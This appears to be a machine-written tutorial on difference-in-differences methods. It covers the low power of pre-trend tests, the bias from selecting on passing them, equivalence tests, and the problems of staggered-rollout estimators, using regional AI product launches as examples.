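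Choosing regions by their gains from adopting is a particular problem because pre-trends can look fine even when the parallel trends assumption fails. Suppose shocks last one quarter, and a region's gain from a tool depends on its shock in the launch quarter. If regions know their gains in advance, that shock affects which regions adopt but is unrelated to earlier outcomes. The pre-trend is therefore flat, but parallel trends still fails, as Ghanem and colleagues (2026) show.

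Marx and colleagues study decision-makers who plan ahead and learn. A school department considering an AI tutor, for example, might try it early to learn whether it works, or wait because the contract is hard to cancel. Neither reason violates parallel trends by itself, as long as what the department knew at the start didn't predict the trend in its pupils' scores.

The problem arises when the department learns from exam results under ordinary teaching, before it has the tutor. One poor year may persuade it that ordinary teaching is failing and lead it to adopt the tutor. If that year was partly bad luck, scores would have recovered anyway. This is Ashenfelter's dip again, even though the department has no rule about adopting after bad years.

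### How a large starting gap makes errors larger

If outcomes partly return to normal, the size of the starting gap matters. Ghanem and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that, when a constant share ρ of any deviation from average persists,

DiD error = (ρ − 1) × gap at launch + difference in later shocks

The last term is zero if the choice of regions was unrelated to shocks after the launch. The formula then gives the 0.409 in the convergence example, where ρ is 0.89⁴. A gap in levels cancels completely only when ρ is 1.

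One check of the formula uses a US job-training programme from the 1970s whose effect is known from a randomised experiment. The experiment found that training raised annual earnings by $1,794. A DiD comparison of 185 participants with 15,992 other workers gives $3,621, which is $1,827 too high. The pre-trend between 1974 and 1975 was $198, with a standard error of $280, so the usual test did not reject parallel trends.

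Participants earned $12,119 less than the comparison group in 1975. Two estimates of ρ for the three years to 1978 are 0.60 and 0.70. If participants were only catching up, these would imply errors of about $4,800 and $3,700, both far larger than the actual error. But participants had also suffered a new setback of $2,049 relative to the comparison group by 1975. Another setback of that size after 1975 would reduce the predicted errors to about $2,800 and $1,600, a range that includes the actual error.

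By these figures, the pre-trend was flat because Ashenfelter's dip offset convergence. At the estimated yearly rate, participants would have narrowed the gap by about $1,850 between 1974 and 1975, but the dip set them back $2,049, leaving them about $200 further behind.

The same formula applies to the Medicaid comparison, where the population-weighted death rate was 53.7 per 100,000 lower in the expansion states in 2013. If ρ were 0.9, the gap would shrink by 5.4 in a year even without any policy, about twice the DiD estimate of −2.6. Ghanem and colleagues' estimates of ρ are close to 1, so the actual error from this source is probably small.

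### Are fixed characteristics harmless?

Researchers often argue that it doesn't matter if a supplier chose regions for their language, wealth or industries, because these characteristics hardly change and DiD subtracts them out. Roth and colleagues give a model in which this is true. Each region has its own constant level, all regions share the same changes over time, and any remaining variation is unrelated to which regions are treated. In this model, a fixed characteristic can affect a region's level but not its growth.

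That condition looks doubtful for AI use. A state's job mix hardly changes in three months, but the part of the gap in Claude use between states that job mix predicts shrank by about 11% in Anthropic's autumn data. If that pace continued, a supplier launching in a state whose job mix predicts a usage index of 2 should expect to measure a false loss in use of about 23% over the following year, relative to a state with average use.

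This evidence is not strong, because the estimate of β is so uncertain. It also concerns Claude use, and a state's job mix might have no effect on trends in other outcomes, such as exam results. Still, it is enough to reject the general claim that fixed characteristics are harmless. A fixed characteristic is a problem if it predicts growth in the outcome being studied.

Adjusting for other differences doesn't always remove the problem. Suppose a supplier chooses rich states, where people buy more AI subscriptions every year. If the outcome depends on current subscriptions, adjusting for last year's number removes only part of the difference. Ghanem and colleagues' 2026 paper shows that the adjusted pre-trends can still be parallel.

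If regions are chosen on a fixed characteristic that affects growth in a stable way, its effect is already visible before the launch, so the pre-trend is more useful evidence than it is when regions are chosen after a bad year. But a new model can change that effect. A state's share of programmers may be unrelated to wage growth for years, until a new model makes programmers far more productive.

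## What a test for pre-trends can detect

The usual pre-trend test checks whether the lead coefficients in an event study differ from zero. Under the most common rule, a study passes if each coefficient's 95% confidence interval includes zero, and the researcher then reports the estimated effect as if the trends were parallel. A joint test instead checks all the coefficients with a single statistic.

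The marketplace study passes the test because the interval around its winter estimate of −3 runs from −8 to +2, which includes zero. That interval implies a standard error of about 2.55 listings, so the test would detect a true pre-trend of 3 listings per quarter in only 22% of samples. The pre-trend would have to be 5 per quarter, as large as the whole estimated effect, to have a 50% chance of detection, and about 7 to have an 80% chance, the usual target when planning a study.

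### Trends that published studies would miss

To measure how much this matters in practice, Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), searched three leading economics journals for papers from 2014 to mid-2018 that used the phrase "event study", and found 70 with an event-study plot. The data needed to reproduce the plot were unavailable for 43 of them, and another 15 lacked standard errors, a reference period or a causal claim, leaving 12 papers.

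All 12 papers plot an interval around each coefficient, and five discuss whether individual coefficients are significant. Only one reports a joint test, and none discusses how large a pre-trend its data could rule out. Journals don't always reject a paper for a significant pre-treatment coefficient, since three of the 12 have at least one.

For each paper, Roth kept the number of periods and the estimated noise, then added a linear differential trend. Roth used two slopes, which the test would detect 50% and 80% of the time, and calculated how wrong the estimated effects would be with each.

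A 95% confidence interval should miss the true effect 5% of the time. If the trend has the slope that the test detects half the time, the interval misses the average effect after treatment between 9% and 76% of the time, depending on the paper. With the steeper slope, the interval misses more than half the time in ten of the 12 papers. In the worst case, a trend that the test detects half the time causes an error larger than the published effect.

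The errors are this large partly because a steady drift builds up after treatment. Over the four quarters after a launch, the average error is 2.5 times the quarterly drift, whereas the coefficient one quarter before the reference period contains only one quarter's drift. Extra periods before the launch make the drift easier to detect because the earliest coefficients contain the most of it.

Extra pre-treatment periods help only if the trends were already diverging during them. Roth gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, where parallel trends before 2019 would reveal very little. Similarly, few people used chatbots before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so parallel wage trends in 2019 are weak evidence about a wage gap that chatbots might open later.

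Roth's results are for linear trends, and a drift that speeds up is harder to detect. Early in an S-curve, the gap between a leading region and a following one widens by more each quarter, so the pre-launch coefficients look fairly flat and the error after the launch is large. Convergence is easier to detect because the gap closes fastest at the start.

The 12 papers may also be atypical. If journals prefer papers with insignificant pre-trends, published papers will include too many with weak tests.

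### How passing the test can make the error larger

Pre-trends tests have another problem besides low power. When the regions' trends really do differ, the studies that pass the test are not a random sample, and their estimates are often further from the truth than those of all studies combined.

The smallest possible event study has one coefficient before the launch and one after. Suppose both have the same standard error, the tool has no effect, and outcomes in the treated regions rise by 1.96 standard errors per period relative to the comparison regions. The true coefficient before the launch is then −1.96 standard errors, which is at the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the test misses the drift half the time. The true coefficient after the launch is +1.96 standard errors, and all of it is bias from the drift.

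In the studies that pass, sampling error has moved the first coefficient towards zero, from −1.96 to −1.16 on average. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the second one moves by half as much:

average error among studies that pass = 1.96 + 0.5 × (1.96 − 1.16) = 2.36

The same calculation for other drifts gives the following results. Drift and error are in standard errors, and a false finding is a statistically significant estimate for a tool that has no effect.

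| Drift per period | Test detects it | Average error, all studies | Average error, studies that pass | False findings, all studies | False findings, studies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 17% | 1.00 | 1.15 | 17% | 20% |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1.96 | 2.36 | 50% | 67% |
| 2.80 | 80% | 2.80 | 3.50 | 80% | 96% |

Roth (2018) explains in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* that the correlation comes from the shared reference period. In the marketplace example, spring is the baseline for both the winter and summer points, so any sampling error in spring affects both. If the errors in the three quarters are independent and have the same variance, half the variance of each point comes from spring, which makes the correlation 0.5.

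Suppose the true gaps are 7, 10 and 15, but sampling error makes spring's measured gap 8. The winter point is then −1 instead of −3, so the regions look almost parallel, and the estimated effect is 7 instead of 5. If spring's measured gap is 12, the winter point is −5 and the estimated effect is 3. The researcher is then more likely to notice the pre-trend and abandon the study, even though its estimate is closer to the true effect of 2.

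Roth (2022) proves that studies that pass the test always have a larger average error than studies overall if the gap keeps moving in one direction, all the coefficients have the same variance, and every pair of them has the same positive correlation. Ashenfelter's dip breaks the first condition because the outcome falls before treatment and recovers afterwards. The sampling error that hides the fall also hides part of the recovery, so the studies that pass have smaller errors on average.

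With the slope that the test detects half the time, passing the test increases the error in the average effect by between 1% and 48% in ten of the 12 papers and reduces it in the other two. For the first period after treatment, the extra error is more than 50% in seven papers and reaches 103% in one. The percentages are larger in the first period because little drift has built up by then, while the extra error from selection is already there. Studies of recent AI products often have only a few periods after the launch, so the first-period figures are probably more relevant to them.

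A study can avoid the extra error by measuring the change from the average of winter and spring instead of from spring alone. If the errors are independent and equally large, this baseline makes the estimated effect unrelated to the winter point, so passing the test no longer distorts it. If trends are parallel, it also reduces the standard error by 13%. But this baseline is earlier, so the estimate includes more drift. In the worked case, the error would be 2.94 whether or not the study passes, which is worse than 2.36. Roth's 2018 draft therefore recommends this kind of estimator only when there are strong independent reasons to expect parallel trends.

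### When screening out studies helps

Some attempted studies have parallel trends and others don't. Requiring a flat pre-trend removes a larger share of the biased studies than of the sound ones, but the biased studies that remain have larger errors than biased studies overall.

Suppose half of all attempted studies have a drift of 1.96 standard errors and the rest have none. If journals published every study, the average error would be 0.98 standard errors. Publishing only the studies that pass the test would lower it to 0.81. But screening raises the average error if more than about 77% of attempted studies have the drift. At 90%, the error rises from 1.76 to 1.95. Roth derives the general result that screening works worst when most designs are bad or when the test barely distinguishes good designs from bad ones.

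This calculation assumes that researchers give up on a study that fails the test. They may instead try another set of comparison regions. If a researcher tries up to five sets, the test detects the drift in each half the time, and the results are independent, at least one set will pass 97% of the time. In practice the results would be correlated, because every comparison uses the same treated regions, but trying several sets would still make a pass much more likely.

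Some journals have referees judge a study's design before they see its results, to reduce publication bias. Roth points out that this doesn't solve the problem if the referees see the pre-trends, because choosing studies by their pre-trends also affects which estimated effects get published.

### Detection rates in larger panels

Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated about 9.8 million datasets to test how well DiD and a related method work in information systems research, which includes studies of online platforms and software rollouts. Each simulated unit has its own level, and its random shocks fade gradually across periods. To study pre-trends, Ghose Chowdhury ran a joint test of all the pre-treatment coefficients on 500 datasets for each of 45 combinations of conditions.

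When trends are parallel, the test rejects about 3% of the time, slightly less than the intended 5%. With 1,000 units and a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period, it detects the drift 63% of the time. Over four periods after a launch, that drift would add an average of 0.125 standard deviations to the estimate. Ghose Chowdhury gives 0.10 to 0.20 standard deviations as the typical effect of changing a recommendation system on how often users click. More than a third of the time, the test would miss a drift that could be mistaken for a real product effect.

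Most regional studies have far fewer than 1,000 units. A comparison of US states has at most 51, including the District of Columbia. State averages are less noisy than data on individual users, so the detection rate doesn't carry over directly. But researchers comparing a few dozen regions can't assume that their test is better than this one.

Ghose Chowdhury also simulated treatments with no effect and a larger drift of 0.10 standard deviations per period. False findings occurred in 72% of all datasets but only 25% of those that passed the test. Passing was therefore informative here, unlike in the worked case, possibly because small samples pass most often and also have wide intervals that rarely exclude zero. The paper instead describes the result as evidence that testing inflates false findings, and the 25% rate is still five times the intended rate.

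Researchers can calculate in advance what their test would detect, and Roth provides software for this. The calculation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about noise. For a study of 500 units over ten periods, Ghose Chowdhury finds that a standard formula gives a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but the actual chance is 59% when shocks persist and 30% of the observations are missing. Persistent shocks and missing observations would also weaken a pre-trend test.

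### Putting the burden of proof on similarity

The null hypothesis of the usual test is that trends are parallel, and a study fails only if the data clearly contradict it. A small study therefore passes easily, while a very large one can fail because of a pre-trend too small to matter. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is instead that the pre-trend is at least as large as some threshold, so a study passes only if the data clearly show that it is smaller.

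In *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, Dette and Schumann (2023) developed equivalence tests for the largest absolute pre-treatment coefficient, the average coefficient and the root mean square (the square root of the average squared coefficient). The choice matters when the gap between treated and control regions moves up and down. If two pre-treatment coefficients are −4 and +4, their average is zero, but the largest absolute coefficient and the root mean square are both 4.

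The researcher has to decide how large a pre-trend can be and still count as negligible. In medical statistics, regulators often set this threshold, but economists have no agreed standard. Dette and Schumann suggest that researchers who can't justify a threshold should report the smallest one at which their study would pass the test. If that threshold is small compared with the estimated effect, differing trends are less likely to explain the result.

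The smallest threshold at which the marketplace study passes the equivalence test at the 5% level is 3 + 1.645 × 2.55, or about 7.2 listings. This is more than the estimated effect of 5, so the result is in serious doubt by Dette and Schumann's standard, although the study passes the usual test. With a much larger sample and a standard error of 0.5, the same pre-trend of 3 would fail the usual test, but the equivalence threshold would fall to 3.8. The larger study gives better evidence, but its result improves only on the equivalence test.

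Bilinski and Hatfield proposed a different comparison in *Nothing to See Here?*. As Dette and Schumann describe it, the researcher estimates the effect with and without an added trend, such as a straight line for the treated group, and checks that the two estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold. This threshold is easier to judge because it is in the same units as the effect. But the researcher has to specify what kind of trend to worry about, and adding the trend makes the estimates less precise.

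The threshold also needs to account for the study's length. In the job-training comparison from the previous section, the pre-trend was $198 in one year, with a standard error of $280, so the smallest threshold it would pass is about $660. That is less than a fifth of the estimated effect of $3,621, but the estimate covers three years, and a drift of $660 a year would add up to $1,980, slightly more than the actual error of $1,827.

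An equivalence test bounds the size of the pre-trend, but Roth and colleagues note that it does not formally guarantee a valid confidence interval for the effect.

### Parallel before, but not after

Kahn-Lang and Lang (2020), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, say that parallel pre-trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends in the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment. They also warn that failing to find a difference in pre-trends does not prove that there is none.

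In one earlier example, a permanent setback just before adoption creates a steep pre-trend, but the DiD estimate is still right. In the other, a new model comes out in launch week, and the estimate is wrong even though the leads are flat. When regions have different launch dates, standard regressions can also distort the leads themselves.

A study with at least two comparison regions can test for some violations after the launch. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (Koumou and Tsyawo, 2026) develops a test for studies with few regions but many periods. Suppose the estimated effect is 5 listings when South is the comparison and 1 when it is West, another waiting region. If that difference is too large to be chance, North's trend can't be parallel to both. But North's outcome enters both estimates, so a shock that affects only North changes them by the same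 amount, and comparing them can't reveal it. A supplier that launches in North because it expects demand to rise there would create this kind of error.

### Intervals that allow for the pre-trend

Testing makes sense only if small violations before treatment justify some conclusion about violations afterwards. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, make this explicit with what they call the conditional extrapolation assumption:

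if S_pre ≤ M, then S_post ≤ S_pre

S measures how much the gap between the groups changes from one period to the next, before treatment (S_pre) and after it (S_post). Researchers can define it as the average change, the largest change or something in between. M is the largest pre-trend they consider acceptable. If the pre-trend is smaller than M, they assume violations after treatment are no worse than those before it. If it is larger, they assume nothing and stop the study.

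For studies that pass, Mikhaeil and Harshaw widen the confidence interval:

estimate ± (κ × estimated S_pre + allowance for sampling error)

The factor κ reflects how violations can build up over time. It is 1 with one period after treatment, and 2.5 with four periods when S is defined as the largest change. The allowance covers sampling error in both the pre-trend and the effect.

In the marketplace example, S_pre is 3 and κ is 1. If both points have a standard error of 2.55, the allowance is about 8.7, so the interval runs from −6.7 to 16.7 instead of the usual 0 to 10. If both standard errors are 0.5, the interval runs from 0.3 to 9.7. Even with unlimited data, it would run from 2 to 8, because the assumption allows a drift of up to 3 in either direction.

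Unlike the usual interval, this one is valid for studies that pass the test even when there is a real pre-trend. This guarantee requires a large sample and a true pre-trend well below M. If M were 4 in the small marketplace study, sampling error could easily put the estimated pre-trend on the wrong side of M. Mikhaeil and Harshaw expect researchers to choose a fairly large M, which makes this unlikely.

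They apply the method to a reform in Vietnam, where the central government abolished elected district councils in selected provinces in 2009. They set M at half the average outcome. The presence of education and cultural programmes and the use of tap water both pass the test, and both intervals include zero. The third outcome, the presence of agricultural support centres, has such a large pre-trend that they report no estimate.

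A threshold of half the average outcome is very permissive. In the marketplace, it would be about 25 listings per quarter, five times the estimated effect. A test with that threshold screens out only studies with very large pre-trend violations, so most of the protection against bias comes from the wider interval.

The definition of S can also change the result. Mikhaeil and Harshaw compare crime in Virginia, which passed a law on carrying guns in 1989, with crime in Maryland, using real state averages and simulated county data. For assaults, the study passes the test when they define S as the average change from year to year and set M to a fifth of the average outcome. It fails when they define S as the largest difference from the reference year and set M to half the average outcome. Researchers who choose their measure after seeing the data could therefore choose whether their study passes.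 A related approach, sensitivity bounds, skips the test and calculates how the conclusion changes as the permitted violation grows.

### What the dispute is about

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024) defend the ordinary test in *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal*. They prove that if trends are parallel throughout, a 95% confidence interval covers the true effect at least 95% of the time in large samples, even among only the studies that pass the test.

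The proof uses the Gaussian correlation inequality, a result about normal distributions. A study passes the test when its estimation errors before treatment fall within a region that is symmetric around zero and has no dents or holes. Its confidence interval covers the true effect when the error after treatment falls within a region of the same kind. Under the inequality, neither event can make the other less likely, so passing the test can't reduce the chance of coverage. This explains why false findings fall from 5% to 4% in the table above when there is no drift. In Roth's 12 papers, the corresponding rate is between 1% and 5%.

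Roth also finds that the test does no harm when trends are parallel, but de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille disagree with him about how much harm it does when they aren't. They conclude that testing is "rarely very harmful" because, in Roth's figures for the average effect, passing the test increases the error by more than 20% in only two of the 12 papers and reduces it in two others. Their conclusion looks weaker for the first period after treatment, where passing increases the error by more than 20% in nine of the 12.

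The 2026 revision of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's *Is Inference Conditional on Not Rejecting a Pre-test Less Reliable than Unconditional Inference?* adds conditions under which passing the pre-test improves the confidence interval's coverage even when the tested assumption is false. In one example from Roth's simulations, which uses the design of a 2014 paper by Bosch and Campos-Vazquez and a trend that the test detects half the time, the interval misses the true effect 49% of the time overall but 28% of the time after a pass. With the design of a 2017 paper by Deryugina, the miss rate instead rises from 49% overall to 75% after a pass.

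Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to count all studies or only those that pass the test. Suppose 100 research teams study tools that have no effect, and each study has a drift of 2.80 standard errors. Without a test, 80 teams report a false effect. With a test, 20 studies pass, and 19 of those report a false effect. Nearly all the published papers are then wrong, which is Roth's concern. But the test also prevents 61 false reports, and de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille count this in its favour, especially if the teams that fail move on to a better method. If those teams instead keep changing their comparison regions until they pass, most of that benefit disappears.

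They also differ over whether the test can be the main reason to believe a study. Mikhaeil and Harshaw assume that researchers start with a plausible reason for parallel trends and use the test to try to refute it. In his 2018 draft, Roth likewise accepts the test as a sanity check when treatment was probably random, but objects when the flat pre-trend is itself the main argument. If the launch order of a regional AI release had a known cause unrelated to local growth, such as a delay in connecting a payment system, parallel trends would be more plausible before anyone looks at the leads. If the company instead chose its most promising markets, a drift is likely. Studies of such launches could easily exceed the 77% break-even point, above which screening on pre-trends makes the published estimates worse.

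## Regions that start at different dates

When an AI product reaches regions in waves, the regions in each wave form a cohort. Until recently, researchers usually analysed all the cohorts together with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

outcome = region effect + quarter effect + b × treated + error

The region effects remove constant gaps between regions, and the quarter effects remove changes that all regions share. "Treated" is 0 before a region gets the product and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the ordinary DiD estimate if every treated region starts on the same date, but it can be badly wrong if they start on different dates, even when trends are exactly parallel.

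### How a useful tool can appear to do nothing

Suppose the marketplace's listing tool adds 1 listing per seller in its launch quarter, and the effect grows by 1 each quarter as sellers learn to use it. Region A gets the tool in quarter 2 and region B in quarter 5. Nothing else changes, so parallel trends holds. Listings per seller, measured from each region's starting level, are:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
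|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Between quarters 4 and 6, B rises from 0 to 2, entirely because of the tool. But A rises from 3 to 5 over the same period, so comparing B with A gives an estimated effect of 2 − 2 = 0. A is a poor comparison region because the tool is still changing its outcome.

The regression makes this kind of comparison automatically. With these numbers b is exactly 0, although the effect averages 2.57 over the seven region-quarters with the tool. A decomposition by the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon, which Roth and colleagues summarise, shows why. It splits b into simple DiD estimates, each comparing a region whose status changes with one whose status doesn't:

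| Comparison | Quarters | Estimate | Weight in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, while B waits | 1–4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| B against A, which already has the tool | 2–6 | −1 | 2/3 |

The estimate is −1 because B's average rises by 1.5 between quarters 2–4 and quarters 5–6, while A's rises by 2.5. The weights depend on launch dates and cohort sizes, so an unsound comparison can easily get the larger weight.

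Another way to write the same result is

b = (1 + 2 + 3)/3 + (1 + 2)/3 − (4 + 5)/3 = 0

The regression gives negative weight to region A's two largest effects. It weights each observation by its actual treatment status minus the status predicted by the region and quarter effects. For A in quarter 5, the predicted status is the share of quarters in which A is treated (5/6), plus the share of regions treated that quarter (1), minus the share of all region-quarters treated (7/12), which equals 1.25. A's actual status is 1, so its weight is negative.

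Comparisons with already-treated regions are harmless if the tool's effect is constant over time, because the tool then causes no further change in those regions' outcomes after its launch. If the effect fades as the novelty wears off, these comparisons make the tool look better than it is.

Adding a region C that never gets the tool raises b from 0 to 1.23. With a very large number of such regions, b would approach 2.08, still below 2.57, because the regression gives each of B's treated quarters four times the weight of each of A's.

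### When the leads pick up later effects

An event-study regression estimates a separate effect for each quarter since launch. With region C included, its estimates are correct in this example because the rollout has the same effect in A and B at each stage. But the estimates can be wrong when the effect differs between cohorts.

Suppose instead that the tool runs on a model that adds 1 listing per seller. In quarter 3, the supplier replaces that model with one that adds 4. Region A has had the tool since quarter 2, B gets it in quarter 3, and C never gets it.

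| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the quarter before launch as the reference, the event-study regression gives:

| | Two quarters before launch | Launch quarter | One quarter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression estimate | −1.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| True average effect | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |

The trends are exactly parallel, even though the lead of −1.2 looks like a pre-trend. The regression fits the same launch effect to A and B, although their effects differ, and the resulting misfit distorts the estimated region and quarter effects. B's estimated region effect is 1.2 too high. Only B has data two quarters before its launch, so the lead for that quarter offsets the error.

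The distortion can also hide a real pre-trend. If B's listings had fallen by 1.2 between quarters 1 and 2, the lead would be zero.

Sun and Abraham (2021), in *Estimating dynamic treatment effects in event studies with heterogeneous treatment effects*, proved the general result that effects from other periods can contaminate any lead or lag. An apparent pre-trend can therefore come entirely from differences in the treatment effect. Flat leads from such a regression are also weak evidence of parallel trends, even in a sample large enough to detect small differences.

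Abadie and colleagues give an example in which the event study does worse than the simpler regression. One state has a constant effect of 1, another starts a period later with a constant effect of 4, and no state remains untreated. The simpler regression gives a reasonable estimate of 2.5, while the event study gives 1 at first and −2 a period later. An AI rollout could easily bias both regressions, since people take time to learn a tool and later regions often get a better version.

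### When every region eventually gets the product

Suppliers often want to launch everywhere, so a study may have no never-treated region. An event study then can't easily distinguish a steadily growing effect from a steady trend. The first table, with only A and B, fits a tool that adds 1 listing per quarter in an otherwise flat market. It fits equally well if the tool has no effect and listings would have grown by 1 per quarter everywhere, but something held B back until its launch. A region without the tool would show whether listings grow anyway.

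Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that a second lead is zero, in addition to the reference period. When Abadie and colleagues dropped the never-treated states from their divorce data, the slope of the whole path of estimated effects depended on which extra lead they set to zero. With the never-treated states included, the choice made no visible difference.

### Estimators that use only untreated comparisons

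Several newer methods avoid comparisons with already-treated regions. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method estimates a separate effect for each cohort in each period:

effect for cohort g in quarter t = (cohort g's change from quarter g − 1 to t) − (the same change in regions still untreated in quarter t)

Here g is the cohort's launch quarter. The researcher then averages these effects using explicit weights, such as cohort size. The comparison group can be all regions that don't have the product yet or only those that never get it.

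Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess propose first estimating region and quarter effects using only untreated observations. The researcher then adds these effects to predict the outcome each treated region would have had in each treated quarter without the product. The actual outcome minus this prediction is the estimated effect for that region and quarter, and the researcher averages these estimates.

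Neither method can recover an effect when no untreated region is left for comparison. With only A and B from the first example, both recover A's effects of 1, 2 and 3 in quarters 2 to 4. They can't estimate any effects for quarters 5 and 6, so B's effect remains unknown. Adding region C lets them recover all seven effects.

They need different versions of parallel trends, as Roth and colleagues explain:

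| | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Last period before launch | All periods before launch |
| When trends must be parallel | From the period before the first launch onwards | In every period |
| Between which regions | The treated cohorts and the chosen comparison group | All cohorts and never-treated regions |

A longer baseline usually gives more precise estimates if shocks are short-lived. If shocks are permanent, older data add nothing, and using only the last period before the rollout gives more precise estimates.

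The longer baseline also increases the bias from drift between regions. Suppose a treated region would gain 1 listing per quarter relative to the waiting regions even without the rollout, and the study has four quarters of data before launch. In the launch quarter, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimate is too high by 1 listing. Borusyak and colleagues' estimate is too high by 2.5, because its baseline is on average 1.5 quarters earlier.

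Abadie and colleagues found the same problem in simulations based on the divorce data, where half the simulated studies had diverging linear trends. Among the simulated studies that passed a pre-trend test, Borusyak and colleagues' method mostly gave more biased estimates than an ordinary event study, especially soon after treatment. The newer methods avoid using already-treated regions as comparisons, but they still depend on parallel trends.

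### Choosing which waiting regions to use

Regions that will get the product later often resemble the early ones more than regions that will never get it. But the later regions may be catching up with the early ones, and they leave the comparison group when the product launches there.

Suppose a supplier launches a useless product in a region with a use index of 2. Another region, with an index of 1, gets it two quarters later, and a third, with an index of 0.5, never does. All three converge at Anthropic's slower rate, β = 0.89. The false effect on use in each quarter with the product is:

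| Comparison group | 1st quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-treated region only | −14% | −25% | −34% | −40% |
| All regions still waiting | −11% | −19% | −34% | −40% |

Including the late region in the comparison group reduces the error at first because its index is closer to the early region's. When the late region gets the product in the third quarter, only the never-treated region is left for comparison, and the false loss jumps from 19% to 34%. The loss would have been 26% if the late region had stayed in the group. A reader could mistake the jump for delayed harm, but most of it comes from the change in the comparison group.

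The never-treated region is the worse comparison here because its gap with the early region is larger, and larger gaps close faster in absolute terms. It would be the better comparison if use there moved in parallel with use in the early region and only the regions due for launch were catching up, for example because the supplier was already advertising in them.

Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, point out that using only never-treated units often discards most of the untreated data, which makes the estimates noisier. Calculating the effect with each comparison group is still a useful check. A large difference between the estimates means that the data are too sparse or that at least one group isn't on a parallel trend.

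### Plots that turn a drift into a jump

A software package that uses different baseline periods for leads and lags can make a steady drift look like a kink or a jump at launch. The kink appears in Roth's simulation, where the treatment has no effect, the drift is 0.5 per period, and the data cover 16 periods before treatment.

The Stata package for Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's method measures leads relative to the earliest period, but lags relative to the average of all periods before treatment. With a constant drift, Roth's formulas give leads that rise from 0 to 7.5 just before treatment, followed by a first lag of only 4.25. The change in baseline causes this drop of 3.25, which could be mistaken for a negative treatment effect.

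Two other packages, fect and did2s, can make the same drift look like a benefit. They measure leads as the gap between actual and predicted outcomes, but they use those same outcomes to make the predictions, which pulls the leads towards zero. When all treated units start together, this multiplies each lead by the share of units that are never treated. In Roth's simulation half the units are untreated, so the last lead is about 1.9 instead of 3.75, and the first lag is again 4.25. If 80% of units were treated, the last lead would be 0.75. A product that reaches most regions could therefore show fairly flat leads and a large jump at launch even if it had no effect.

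Roth recommends using the same baseline for leads and lags, or plotting them separately. The R package for de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method produced a false kink when he first tested it in January 2024, but a later version's plot matches the traditional one.

A common baseline doesn't solve every problem with staggered dates, because different cohorts contribute to different points in the event study. In an example from Abadie and colleagues, two states have constant effects of 1 and 4. A correct average would be 2.5 in the launch period but 1 in the next, because only the state with the smaller effect has data that late. The average effect seems to fade although neither state's effect changes. In Abadie and colleagues' divorce data, the eight earliest leads come only from South Dakota, the last state to reform.

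Standard errors for such points are often too small. In Abadie and colleagues' simulations, checking each lead separately with the usual clustered standard errors wrongly rejected parallel trends 43% of the time. Correcting for the number of leads reduced the rate to 15%, still well above the intended 5%. Researchers can limit these problems by grouping distant leads, plotting each cohort separately, or using the same set of cohorts at every point.

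### When later regions get a better model

Methods that allow effects to differ between cohorts don't show why those effects differ. In the example with the model upgrade, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method correctly estimates an effect of 1 for A in quarter 2, and 4 for both regions in quarter 3. Averaged by time since launch, the effect rises from 2.5 in the launch quarter to 4 one quarter later. The rise comes entirely from the new model, but it could be mistaken for sellers learning to use the tool.

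The cohort estimates don't rule out learning, either. A's sellers may have improved with practice, while B's sellers may simply have had more to gain from the start. Each available comparison changes two things at once:

| Comparison | The same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| A in Q2 with A in Q3 | Region | Exposure time, model version |
| A in Q2 with B in Q3 | Exposure time | Region, model version |
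| A in Q3 with B in Q3 | Model version | Region, exposure time |

A region's exposure time is the calendar date minus its launch date, so any two of these determine the third. Adding more regions wouldn't necessarily make it possible to separate their effects. Demographers have the same problem with age, birth year and calendar year. In a software rollout, the calendar date also determines the model version, unless the supplier runs different versions in different places.

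Periods between upgrades can partly separate the effect of learning from the effect of a new model. If a region's effect changes while the model stays the same, a new version can't be the cause, so learning becomes a more plausible explanation. If the effect then jumps in every treated region on the day of an upgrade, the new model is the likely cause. This comparison is less clear if people in the regions still waiting for the rollout can use the new model through another product.

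If the model is upgraded during the rollout, an average over all cohorts may not describe any version that people can still use. A study that reports effects by cohort and quarter, along with the dates of model upgrades, is much more useful to a region deciding now whether to adopt the tool.

### How much the choice of estimator matters in practice

In the divorce data, the estimators mostly give similar results. The simple regression gives −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, while the event-study estimates for the years after reform average about −0.28. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's method gives nearly the same path as the event study. Abadie and colleagues suggest that the many never-treated states help explain why the simple regression does well. About 40% of states didn't reform during the period, but a study of a worldwide product launch may not have such a large untreated group.

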